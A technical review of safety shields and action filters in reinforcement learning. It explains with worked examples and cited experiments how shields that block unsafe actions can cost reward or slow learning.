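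The results fit the theorem, but they do not measure the conservatism gap, because nobody knows how much reward the best safe policy earns in these tasks. On Circle, that policy must earn at least as much as the agent under the rollout-based filter, so the other methods earned less than the best safe policy could. Matching their reward is therefore weak evidence that a filter does not reduce reward. The rollout-based filter may also block safe actions, since it rejects any action after which its fallback policy fails to stop the car, even if a better fallback would succeed.

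### Shields that allow some risk

Some safety rules allow a small probability of failure. Blocking individual actions does not work well under these rules, because whether a risk is acceptable depends on what other risks the agent takes.

Suppose the robot may fail on at most 5% of its trips. An old bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing, and crossing it instead of taking the road adds 1 to the reward on average. The robot reaches the bridge at once on half its trips. On the others it waits in a queue and arrives 20 steps later, when a discount factor of 0.9 per step has cut the extra reward to 0.12. A shield that compares the risk of each crossing with the 5% limit always blocks the bridge, so the robot gains nothing. The best safe policy crosses only on early arrivals, so it fails on exactly 5% of trips and gains 0.5 on average.

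A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this. The robot is at the same bridge early and late, so it must cross equally often at both times. To stay within the limit, it can cross at most half the time, which gains about 0.28. The difference arises because the discount reduces the value of later rewards but not the weight of later risks.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the missing information to the state. For each state they first compute an upper bound on the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Each state then also carries a safety level, the probability of failure that the agent may still use up. At the start, this is the limit p for the whole trip. At each step the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and a safety level for every possible next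 state. The shield enforces two rules:

- the average of the next levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level;
- no level may be lower than the smallest risk computed for that state.

In the bridge example, the robot starts with a level of 0.05. It assigns a level of 0.10 to arriving at once and 0 to joining the queue, and these average 0.05. It can then cross the bridge if it arrives with a level of 0.10 and take the road if it arrives with a level of 0.

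The safety proof works by induction on the number of steps. A robot in a safe state has no chance of failing within zero steps, so its level is at least that chance. Suppose that, from every state, the chance of failure within n steps is no more than the level. The chance of failure within n + 1 steps is then at most the average level at the next state, which the first rule keeps at or below the current level. The level is therefore an upper limit on the risk of failure over any number of steps.

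Hamel-De le Court and colleagues show that the shield loses no reward by taking any safe policy and labeling each next state with the policy's true probability of failure from there. If the computed smallest risks are exact, these labels satisfy both rules, so the shield allows every safe policy, including the best one. If the computed risks are slightly too high, the best value within the shield still approaches the best safe value as the error shrinks, provided some policy has a failure probability strictly below p. Otherwise, even a tiny overestimate could rule out every policy.

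Setting p to zero gives almost the same shield as that of Alshiekh and colleagues. Oh and colleagues present their theorem as the first proof that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower final performance. The earlier result already shows this for finite processes, but the theorem by Oh and colleagues adds continuous states and an agent that knows nothing about the filter.

The shield with safety levels needs a model of everything relevant to safety, and the extra number makes the state space larger. In experiments with limits from 0.1% to 5%, agents stayed within the limit throughout training. The tasks included grid worlds and a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states. In the grid worlds, the shielded agents reached almost the highest possible reward. In two bridge-crossing tasks, however, they learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent, which could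 take the dangerous direct route.

CPO and another method based on cost limits did not optimise reward in all the tasks, apparently in part because the limits were so tight. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the limit to 50%, CPO reached the optimal policy in two of the simpler tasks, but more slowly than the shielded agent.

### Risk allowances without a model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) extends the idea to agents that have no model of the environment. Its algorithm, ProSh, includes the remaining expected-cost budget in each state. A neural network called the backup critic estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. If the agent's plan would exceed the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. For example, if the agent proposes an action with an expected cost of 1, the safest action costs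 0 and the remaining budget is 0.5, the shield uses the safest action half the time. A shield that could only accept or reject the proposed action would have to reject it, losing all of that action's reward.

The guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic's largest error is Δ and the discount factor for costs is c, the expected cost can exceed the starting budget by up to 2Δ/(1 − c). The experiments used c = 0.995, so the excess could be up to 400 times the largest error. With budgets of 5 or 10, an error of only 0.01 would allow an excess of up to 4.

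ProSh preserves the best safe reward, up to the critic's error, only if the environment is deterministic, meaning that each action has exactly one possible next state. In a random environment, the remaining budget has to be divided among the possible next states. An agent with a model can choose the division freely, because the shield can use the model's probabilities to check the weighted average. ProSh lacks these probabilities, so it follows a fixed rule that gives each next state its estimated minimum cost plus a surplus that is the same for all of them.

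In the bridge example, the minimum cost is 0 in both cases because the road is always available. If a collapse costs 1 and we ignore the discount on costs, the rule gives the robot a budget of 0.05 whether it arrives early or late. The robot can then cross half the time in each case, gaining 0.28 instead of 0.5. It may leave the late share unused, but it cannot transfer that share to early arrivals. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because the budget doesn't have to be split between random outcomes. The agent can still act at random there, because it sets a separate budget for each action. For random environments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning how to allocate the risk.

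The ProSh experiments cover six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. ProSh kept its cost within budget throughout training in two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in two circle tasks. The reward it gave up for safety varied by task. When a simple robot had to reach a goal among hazards, ProSh kept its average cost below the limit but earned less reward than CPO, which exceeded the limit. On a hopping task, another method that tracks the remaining budget was also safe and earned more reward than ProSh.

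### Rules that something must eventually happen

The shields described so far only prevent bad events. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents a shield that also enforces rules that something good must keep happening, such as a robot's regular visits to a charging station. The shield adjusts the action probabilities of a trained policy, setting those of unsafe actions to zero. If the robot keeps passing a junction without turning towards the charger, the shield raises the probability of that turn a little more each time, and resets the increase once the robot takes it. Users can change the size of the increase while the robot is running.

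Anand and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, there are settings at which the shielded policy's discounted reward is within ε of the original policy's. The proof relies on gentle enforcement, with increases small enough that the first few thousand steps go almost exactly as they would without a shield. Later steps barely count towards the discounted total. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 1,000 adds up to at most 0.0043. The shield can therefore keep the loss small by delaying the visit to the charger.

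The theorem assumes that the agent can still satisfy the rule from every state, which excludes states from which failure is inevitable. The result therefore does not show that blocking unsafe actions adds little regret. Anand and colleagues suggest handling unsafe actions during training, for instance with a shield that gives the agent a list of safe actions.

For average reward per step, where postponing a loss does not reduce it, they also require that the robot can get from any state in the winning region to any other. Suppose the only charger lies across a one-way bridge, in a district where trips earn 5 instead of 8. A robot that delays crossing long enough loses little discounted reward, but its long-run average still falls to 5 no matter how late it crosses.

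## Why shields block safe actions and what that costs

A shield has no conservatism gap if it can identify every safe action. Most shields cannot, because their designers have a rough model of the environment, limited computing time or too little data. Such a shield blocks any action it cannot confirm is safe. How much reward the agent loses, and whether more training can recover it, depends on why the shield cannot confirm that these actions are safe.

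### Worst-case gusts and coarse models

Suppose the robot drives beside the canal, and gusts can push it up to 5 cm sideways at each step. A shield that guards against every possible sequence of gusts must assume that they all blow towards the water. Over ten steps that adds up to 50 cm, so the shield keeps the robot half a metre from the edge. If the gusts are independent and equally likely to have any strength in either direction, they mostly cancel out, and they push the robot more than 27 cm towards the water in only about one in a thousand ten-step runs. The worst-case distance grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the typical distance grows only with the square root of that number.

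This kind of caution made the delivery drone described earlier detour round two buildings and lose reward. Whether that loss is a conservatism gap depends on the safety rule. If the rule forbids any risk of a crash, the drone has to take the detour, and the loss comes from the rule itself. If the rule allows a 5% risk, the detour is unnecessary and the loss is a gap.

A coarse model has a similar effect. An abstraction groups many states together, and the shield has to assume the robot is in the most dangerous state in the group. Suppose the abstraction records all speeds between 4 and 6 m/s as "fast". If the robot's brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, it needs 4 m to stop from 4 m/s and 9 m to stop from 6 m/s. A robot that approaches the canal at just over 4 m/s with 7 m to spare can stop in time, but the shield has to allow 9 m for any "fast" robot, so it blocks the approach.

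Engineers accept such losses because exact shields take a lot of computation. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) cites a shield for a similar task with several moving agents. That shield took about six hours to compute, although it covered only the next ten steps. The paper's own shield analyses only the situations that could arise at the agent's next decision, and it does this while the agent is on its way there.

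A shield can use an abstraction of the environment without blocking the best safe behaviour. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their robust shield on a version of Pacman with up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for each position of Pacman and the ghost. Coins affect the reward but not safety, so the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states. The researchers prove that such a shield still allows the best safe behaviour, up to computational error, if the history the shield observes determines the full history. The game meets this condition because Pacman's path determines which coins are left.

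Without that condition, leaving out information can reduce reward even if it has no bearing on safety. Suppose the robot may fail on at most 5% of its trips, a bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing, and half of all parcels, at random, are urgent. Crossing the bridge earns an extra reward of 1 with an urgent parcel and nothing with any other. The best safe policy crosses with every urgent parcel and gains 0.5 per trip on average. A shield that cannot observe urgency cannot establish that the robot will avoid the bridge on other trips, so it limits the risk on every trip to 5%. The robot can then cross with only half of its urgent parcels, which reduces the average gain to 0.25.

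### Fixed limits on risk

Könighofer and colleagues define an action's risk as the probability of a violation within a set number of steps, assuming that the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. They propose two rules for comparing this risk with a threshold:

- The absolute rule allows an action if its risk is at most λ. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one.
- The relative rule allows an action if δ times its risk is at most the lowest risk available. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 2%, it allows risks of up to 4%.

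The relative rule adapts to dangerous situations, where every choice carries some risk. But if one action has no risk, the rule blocks every action with any risk, for any δ above zero. For example, if one road at a junction is perfectly safe, the rule would block crossing a bridge with a one-in-a-million chance of collapse.

The team tested the absolute rule on a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before its opponent does, and loses if it crashes. The shield looked 15 steps ahead. One agent earned 30 points per apple and 100 for winning by eating apples, and lost 100 for a defeat or a tie. Over 270,000 training steps, it earned more with a shield than without, whether λ was 0.01 or 0.5.

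The agents with the strict limit of 0.01 earned slightly less than the agent with the limit of 0.5. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was a small risk of a collision, which gave the opponent time to finish first.

A strict shield can also raise the reward of a reckless agent. A second agent earned points for winning by any means, including cutting off the other snake. After training without a shield, it won 870 of 1,000 games when it played without one and 913 when it played with a shield at λ = 0.01.

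### Too little time to recover

This kind of shield blocks too little when its horizon is short, because it doesn't check for violations beyond the horizon. A short horizon has the opposite effect in model predictive shielding (MPS). Like the rollout-based filter in the car experiments, MPS simulates a fallback policy, such as braking, and allows an action only if the fallback can then reach a safe resting state within N steps. If a robot needs six steps to brake from full speed and N is five, the shield blocks full speed even on an empty road.

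In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) describe the simulation length N as a trade-off between computing time and conservatism. Beyond a certain length, a longer simulation hardly changes which actions the shield allows.

The fallback policy itself can also lose reward. It usually ignores the task, so it may halt the robot behind a parked cart when the robot could safely drive round. Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting loss recovery regret. Let V\*(s) be the highest discounted reward available from state s, and let Q\*(s, b) be the reward from taking the fallback action b there and acting optimally afterwards. Recovery regret is the average of

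V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b)

over the steps of the shielded policy, where steps without an intervention count as zero. The average uses the same discounted weights as the performance difference lemma, so dividing it by 1 − γ gives the total reward lost through interventions. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the shield intervenes on 20% of steps at a loss of 0.5 each time, recovery regret is 0.1 and the total loss is 1.

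Dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS) replaces the fallback action with the first step of a plan. When the shield blocks an action, a planner searches for the n-step path with the highest reward. The fallback policy must be able to recover from every state on the path. To account for what happens after n steps, the planner adds the learner's estimate of future reward, multiplied by γⁿ. If the search finds no plan, the fallback policy takes over.

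Recovery regret falls exponentially with n because the planner calculates the first n rewards exactly and weights any error in the learner's estimate by γⁿ. If the largest such error is B, the planner overrates the path it picks by at most γⁿB and underrates the best path by at most the same amount. Its first action is therefore at most 2γⁿB worse than the best one, plus any loss from an incomplete search.

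With γ = 0.9 and B = 10, this limit is 11.8 for a plan of 5 steps, 2.4 for 20 steps and 0.1 for 50. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten candidate actions per step, there are 100,000 plans of 5 steps and 10²⁰ plans of 20. The theorem assumes unlimited search and an exact model of an environment without randomness. In the experiments, the planner searched 5 steps ahead, examined about 1,000 states per decision and took 0.4 seconds on average.

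Banerjee and colleagues compared the methods on 13 simulated tasks, with five runs each. In the hardest tasks, the robot had to pass through openings in two rotating circular walls to reach a goal. The table gives the average reward at the end of training and the number of interventions per episode.

| Task | Reward, MPS | Reward, DMPS | Interventions, MPS | Interventions, DMPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
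| Obstacle beside the route | 8.6 | 32.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Obstacle on the route | −1.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One rotating wall, robot steers by acceleration | 11.6 | 11.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Two thick rotating walls, robot steers by acceleration | −0.9 | 13.0 | 239.8 | 24.2 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two-wheeled robot | 8.5 | 13.0 | 106.2 | 18.4 |

CPO and two other methods without a shield earned negative rewards in all eight tasks with moving obstacles, because they learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles. REVEL, which learns policies in a form that software can verify, earned less than DMPS in all five static tasks.

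The conservatism gap is the same for MPS and DMPS because both use the same test to decide which actions to block. Every state in a DMPS plan has to pass that test, so an agent under MPS could behave exactly like the trained DMPS agent without triggering the shield. The 13.9-point difference between the two methods on the fourth task is therefore a loss from learning inside the shield. The fallback policy kept pushing the MPS agent back from the first wall, and in most runs the agent never learned to get past it. The first two tasks show a similar loss with no interventions.

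On a task with two thick walls, planning depth also affected how well agents performed early in training, but not their final reward. Planning only a single step, however, did not work.

Planning further ahead cannot close the conservatism gap. Suppose the best route crosses a railway and the fallback policy can only brake. If braking would leave the robot on the tracks, the shield blocks the crossing however far ahead the robot plans. The theorem does not account for this loss because its proof assumes that the planner can take the best path.

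### Margins around a learned model

If the agent has to learn how the environment behaves, the shield needs a margin for statistical error. Goodall and Belardinelli use Gaussian processes to predict the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. Their shield simulates the proposed action followed by a simple fallback controller, and surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid of plausible states. It allows the action only if every ellipsoid stays within the safety limits and the last one lies in a region where the controller can keep the agent forever.

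For a tolerated risk of 0.00001 per step, each ellipsoid extends about 4.3 standard deviations from the prediction. Suppose the model starts with a standard deviation of 1 m for the effect of an action, and the sensors have an error of 0.1 m. The margin is 4.3 m before any measurements, about 0.42 m after one and about 0.04 m after 100. But the shield must also allow for the sensor error in the robot's current position, which alone requires a margin of 0.43 m, however much the agent learns about its actions.

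In ten simulated tasks, the shielded agents had no violations by the end of training, although some occurred early, before the model was accurate. On the task with an obstacle on the route, the shielded agent averaged 22.9, compared with 20.2 for DMPS and −1.8 for MPS. The difference from DMPS is well within the random variation between runs. DMPS and MPS also had an exact model and ran on a version of the task without disturbances or sensor noise, so the comparison does not isolate how much the margin lowers the score.

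Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do bound the reward lost with their robust shield, which limits the probability of failure under every plausible model. Suppose model error could put the best safe policy's risk 0.02 above the limit, and the agent also has a cautious policy whose worst plausible risk is 0.05 below it. If the agent chooses the cautious policy at random on 0.02/(0.05 + 0.02) = 29% of trips, its worst plausible risk is at the limit. It gives up at most 29% of the difference in reward between the two policies.

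Model errors accumulate over a trip, so the proof follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to a safer one. Let η be the largest error in the transition probabilities for one step, and κ the distance between the cautious policy's worst plausible risk and the limit. Ignoring errors in the computed risks, the loss is at most

γᵀ + Tη/(κ + Tη)

as a share of the largest possible difference in reward between two policies. The first term is the cost of switching, and the designer can use whichever T gives the lowest total. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, the lowest total is 40%. Reducing η to 0.0001, which takes about 100 times as much data, lowers it to 9%.

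In the experiments, the team sampled each action in each state between 10 and 20,000 times. With too few samples on a slippery version of Pacman, the range of plausible probabilities was so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. With more samples, the reward rose close to that of agents whose shield used the exact probabilities. Comparing these two shields is a good way to measure how much reward the margin loses, because both enforce the same rule. Agents whose shield used estimated probabilities without a margin often earned high rewards on little data, but they frequently broke the safety limit.

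### When the data cannot grow

In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed dataset recorded by an earlier policy. If that policy rarely took some action, a shield may block the action permanently. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to put an interval around each transition probability. It computes each action's highest plausible risk of failure, assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, and blocks the action if this risk reaches a threshold.

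One of their four tasks is Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery 8 × 8 grid to a goal without falling into holes. The grid has up to 768 transitions if each action can lead to three squares. To have a 90% chance that every interval is correct, the shield needs a margin of 0.22 for an action with 100 observations and 0.022 for one with 10,000. The threshold was 0.2, so with 100 observations the margin alone could block an action next to a hole.

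On small datasets, the shielded agents almost always avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, and earned just above zero. Unshielded agents also missed the goal, and their policies included unsafe actions. On large datasets, the shielded agents did at least as well as the others. The margin therefore delayed good performance in this task without lowering it permanently, but an agent limited to a small dataset never performs well. In the team's version of Pacman, even the worst 1% of shielded runs earned more than the average unshielded run.

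A fixed threshold allows more actions as the dataset grows, because narrower intervals lower the worst plausible risks. The earlier policies in these experiments were partly random. On some tasks, the shielded version of the earlier policy got less reward with more data, because the shield let through more of that policy's risky actions.

Galesloot and colleagues also ignore risks the agent has already taken, to keep the computation manageable. Ten successive actions with a 10% risk each would all pass a threshold of 20%, although at least one of them would fail 65% of the time. The same threshold would block a single action with a 21% risk on an otherwise safe trip.

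### When conditions change

A learned model can also go out of date. A robot carrying a heavy parcel needs more room to brake, but it may have no sensor to measure the load. A shield designed for the heaviest parcel would block actions that are safe with lighter ones. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) instead estimate such hidden conditions from the robot's recent movements. They first train a set of functions whose weighted sums can describe many versions of the environment. During a trip, the system finds the weights for these functions that best fit the latest observations, without retraining the agent.

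The shield uses conformal prediction to set its margin from the model's past errors. With 99 past errors and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The margin shrinks as predictions improve, and an adaptive version can widen it again when conditions change. The shield samples several actions from the agent's policy and removes those whose predicted outcomes are too close to danger.

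In Safety Gymnasium tasks, including some with hidden conditions outside the training range, the method had fewer violations and a better balance between reward and safety than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantee is weaker than those of the other shields in this section because it relates prediction errors to the average rate of violations over time.

### Comparisons with agents that break the rule

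More training cannot recover reward lost to a worst-case bound, a coarse model or a fixed threshold, because the shield stays the same. Statistical margins mainly slow learning, as long as new data keep arriving. Experiments often don't separate lasting losses from slower learning. Many also compare shielded agents with agents that break the safety rule, so the difference in reward includes the reward lost by following the rule as well as the conservatism gap.

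One of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks rewards a cart for moving at a set speed while it keeps a pole upright. Their shielded agent earned 30.7 and was always safe at the end of training. CPO earned 152.0 with a 98% chance of staying safe, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 171.0 with an 81% chance. The shielded agent's shortfall of about 121 against CPO combines the reward lost to the rule itself, the conservatism gap and any loss from learning. DMPS earned 65.1 without violations, which suggests that part of the shortfall is avoidable, but it ran on an easier version of the task.

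Comparisons with unshielded agents can also hide the reward lost when a shield blocks safe moves. In Snake, a crash already deducts 100 points, so a shielded agent can earn more than an unshielded one even if its shield blocks many safe moves.

Goodall and Belardinelli's results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards, don't show how much reward the robot could earn by hopping safely. Their shield intervened at every one of the 1,000 steps, so the fallback controller controlled the robot throughout, and the robot earned its 1,000 points just for staying upright. MPS and DMPS also scored 1,000, while CPO scored 1,005 with occasional violations. The small gap between these scores is therefore not evidence that the shield gives up little reward.

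## How corrected actions affect learning

A shield that allows the best safe policy can still keep an agent from finding it quickly, or at all. When the shield replaces an action, the agent proposes one action but observes the result of another. What the agent learns then depends on which of the two the learning algorithm credits with the reward.

### One update under each rule

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates the total future reward for every action in every state. After each step it moves an estimate part of the way towards a target, which is the reward for that step plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. Suppose the robot is at the top of the ramp, with estimates of 8 for full speed, 4 for walking pace and 4 for the road. It proposes full speed, the shield makes it take the ramp at walking pace, and the trip ends with a reward of 6. The table shows the estimates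 after one update that moves halfway to the target.

| Rule | Full speed | Walking pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 8 | 4 |
| Credit the proposed action | 7 | 4 |
| Credit the proposed action, minus a penalty of 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Credit the executed action | 8 | 5 |
| Credit both actions | 7 | 5 |
| Credit the executed action and give the proposed one −1 | 3.5 | 5 |

If the algorithm credits only the proposed action, the estimate for full speed falls towards 6. This estimate is correct as long as the shield stays on, because proposing full speed then earns 6. Oh and colleagues use this rule in their theorem on perfect filters. But learning this way can be slow. If the shield turns ten different unsafe speeds into walking pace, the robot has to learn the same value ten times.

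Crediting only the executed action can mislead the robot permanently. Suppose the shield replaces full speed with the road, which earns 5, although walking pace is safe and earns 6. The robot's estimate for full speed stays at 8 because no update changes it. The robot therefore keeps proposing full speed, even if it has learned from occasional random choices that walking pace earns 6. It loses 1 per trip forever, although the shield allows the best safe policy. The robot can avoid this by choosing only among the allowed actions, as it does when the shield gives it a list.

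A penalty encourages the robot to propose walking pace itself. This doesn't change which policy is best, since a robot that proposes the best safe action is never penalized. But the robot must observe what makes an action unsafe. In the water tank, suppose a learner observes the water level but not when the valve last opened. It would average the penalties into its estimate for closing the valve, and might avoid closing it even when that is safe and useful.

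*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) points out that the choice of rule also depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, so they have to record the proposed action. Off-policy algorithms can learn from other policies' data, so they can treat the filter as an expert and record the executed action.

### Ranked proposals in a grid world

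Alshiekh and colleagues tested some of these rules on a robot in a 15 × 9 grid. The robot had to visit two coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the centre. It learned by Q-learning and proposed either one move or a ranked list of three. Unsafe proposals received either a punishment or the reward of the executed move. The algorithm updated these proposals as well as the executed move, so one step could produce up to four updates.

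Over 100 episodes, only the robot with a list of three and no penalty found the best path. The others settled on a worse one. Alshiekh and colleagues don't explain why, but the list probably helped because the robot had only four possible moves, so the shield had to make its own choice only if all three ranked moves were unsafe. When a robot proposed a single unsafe move, the shield replaced it with an arbitrary safe one, which could lead away from the goal. The other robots might also have found the best path with more training.

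Penalties did no visible harm in a second grid (9 × 9), where the robot was not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps. A shielded robot with a list of three and penalties reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions did not.

### Many proposals, one executed action

When actions are continuous, such as a speed, many filters use projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The nearest safe action may not be the best safe action. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that projection can therefore make a policy from Q-learning suboptimal, even if Q-learning's value estimates are correct.

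For example, suppose the robot chooses its speed v in km/h and the gap d in metres that it keeps to the cart ahead. Its reward is −(v − 8)² − (d − v)², so without a safety rule it would choose v = 8 and d = 8. If the speed limit is 5, projection changes the speed to 5 but leaves the gap at 8, for a reward of −9 − 9 = −18. The best safe choice is v = 5 and d = 5, with a reward of −9. Gros and colleagues recommend searching the safe set for the action with the best estimate, both when the robot acts and when the algorithm computes its targets.

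Projection causes a different problem for algorithms that improve a policy by following a gradient. Actor-critic algorithms train one neural network, the policy, to propose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their value. In the simplest version, each update shifts the proposed action in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

Suppose the reward now depends only on speed and equals −(v − 4)², so 4 km/h is best. The robot proposes 7, the filter executes 5, and the reward is −1. Proposals of 6.9 and 7.1 also lead to 5 and a reward of −1. The slope of the reward at a proposal of 7 is therefore zero, so the algorithm does not change the proposal. The robot keeps driving at 5, although 4 is safe and earns a higher reward.

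Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this effect action aliasing. It removes the slope only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set. If the limit applies only to the robot's speed, the robot can still learn to steer better. At a corner where several limits meet, the slope can vanish in every direction. The effect does no harm if the filter executes the best safe action, for example if the best safe speed is 5.

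Random exploration can help the learner leave the flat region. If the robot starts from a proposal of 7 km/h and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 2 km/h, about 16% of its proposals fall below 5 km/h, and it can discover that slower speeds earn more. If it starts from 15 km/h, only about one proposal in 3.5 million falls below 5 km/h.

### The filter as part of the environment or the policy

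Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic evaluates proposed actions. They can also make it the last layer of the policy, so that the critic evaluates executed actions and the algorithm differentiates through the filter. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way, but the learner may get closer to it with one approach than with the other.

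In the example, a critic that rates executed speeds has a slope of −2 at 5 km/h, which correctly indicates that the robot should slow down. But to update the policy, the algorithm multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed speed changes with the proposed speed. That rate is zero above the limit, so the product is also zero. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would also have zero slope at 7 km/h. But a real critic is a neural network with errors, which may give it enough slope to change the proposed speed.

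Gros and colleagues derive the factor the algorithm needs to differentiate through the filter. For limits with flat surfaces, this factor is a matrix that removes the part of the slope perpendicular to the limits the action has reached. Without it, the gradient is generally biased. For instance, if a policy's parameters affect both speed and steering, an update might give up better steering for a change in proposed speed that has no effect. Including the matrix does not solve aliasing, however, because the correct gradient is the one that vanishes.

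When a policy is stochastic, correction moves many proposed actions to the same points on the edge of the safe set, where the usual gradient formula breaks down. Gros and colleagues show that the algorithm can instead use the probability of the proposed action together with the advantage of the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements make identical updates in algorithms such as A2C, which has a stochastic policy and a critic that rates states instead of actions.

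The arrangements do differ for TD3, an algorithm with a deterministic policy. The table shows the average total reward after training in four simulated tasks. Numbers closer to zero are better. Columns with a penalty or remedy show the best result among the settings Markgraf and colleagues tried.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
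| Balance a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Stabilise a quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Steer round obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Manage a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without changes, putting the filter in the policy gave clearly worse results in three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. The last column covers two remedies. The first adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the quantity that the policy minimises. This pulls a proposal of 7 towards 5, but the pull fades as the proposal approaches the limit, so the proposal may never reach 4. The second trains another critic to predict all future penalties for corrections, which can bring proposals inside the safe set. The second critic did better in the pendulum, quadrotor and energy tasks. The distance penalty did better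 among obstacles, where the best safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set.

In every task, putting the filter in the policy and adding a remedy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment and adding a penalty, according to the team's statistical tests. But the filter in the policy had more chances to do well, because the team tried two remedies with four weights each and only one kind of penalty. Training with the filter in the policy also took about 3 to 12 times as long, because differentiating through the filter takes a lot of computation.

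The size of the penalty strongly affected performance. In the pendulum task, A2C's reward was −177 without a penalty, −25 with a penalty weight of 0.5 and −156 with a weight of 2. In the obstacle task, raising the weight from zero to 2 lowered its reward from −19 to −56 and increased the average number of interventions from 57 to 100. The shortest path there runs close to the obstacles, so a learner that varies its actions at random has trouble following it without triggering the filter.

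### Training with the filter on

A policy that trains without a filter never encounters the filter's corrections until it runs with one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues showed the effect of this on a small drone that had to follow a path within fixed limits. With the filter on, a policy trained without it tracked the path poorly. Such a policy can also chatter, meaning that it repeatedly pushes against a limit and the filter pushes back, which makes the motion jerky. Training with the filter made the drone fly more smoothly and follow the path more closely.

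The team combined three changes to training. The filter corrected every action, the learner received a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The last change prevents a drone from starting an episode when it can no longer avoid a crash. Together, the changes eliminated violations during training and reduced the data the learner needed.

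A filter's corrections can slow learning by obscuring the link between a proposed action and its result, but they also speed it up by keeping the learner out of states where it has little to gain.

### When blocking unsafe actions speeds learning

The second effect is largest when failures end episodes early and rewards are rare. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, by Carr, Jansen and colleagues, studies agents that cannot observe their exact state. Their shield tracks every state the agent could be in. It allows an action only if the agent could still be certain of avoiding danger and eventually reaching the goal, whichever of those states is the true one. The shield needs to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

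Suppose an agent starts with three choices: one leads to a dead end, one to a region where it will reach the goal, and one to a region with a small risk of disaster. If it picks at random, it learns about the goal region in only a third of its episodes. The shield blocks the other two choices, so every episode provides useful data.

In Obstacle, one of the six grid tasks, an agent that moved at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, learned this task much faster with the shield because it received the reward for reaching the goal far more often.

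In the Evade task, where the agent has to reach a goal without meeting a moving robot, the shield made little difference to the reward. It often blocked nothing, and when it did block a move, another was usually just as good. The collisions it prevented were also very unlikely, so an unshielded agent rarely suffered from risking them. A shield does not guide the agent to the goal either. A random agent reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, so most episodes still gave no reward.

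The benefit of a shield also depends on how hard the task is to learn without one. When Carr and colleagues let the agents observe the full state, REINFORCE quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks even without a shield.

### Removing the shield after training

Engineers might use an overly conservative shield only early in training, then switch it off to close the conservatism gap. Carr and colleagues tried this after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either removing the shield at once or applying it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. The table shows the average number of violations across the six tasks, counting at most one per episode.

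| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden removal | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual removal | 27 | 5 |

Agents that lost the shield suddenly still earned more reward than agents that had never had one, because they had already learned how to reach the goal. But all 1,867 of their violations happened in the last 4,000 episodes, so nearly half of those episodes ended in a violation. Agents that lost the shield gradually earned almost as much reward as those that kept it. They occasionally experienced the bad results of actions the shield would have blocked, while the shield still prevented most failures.

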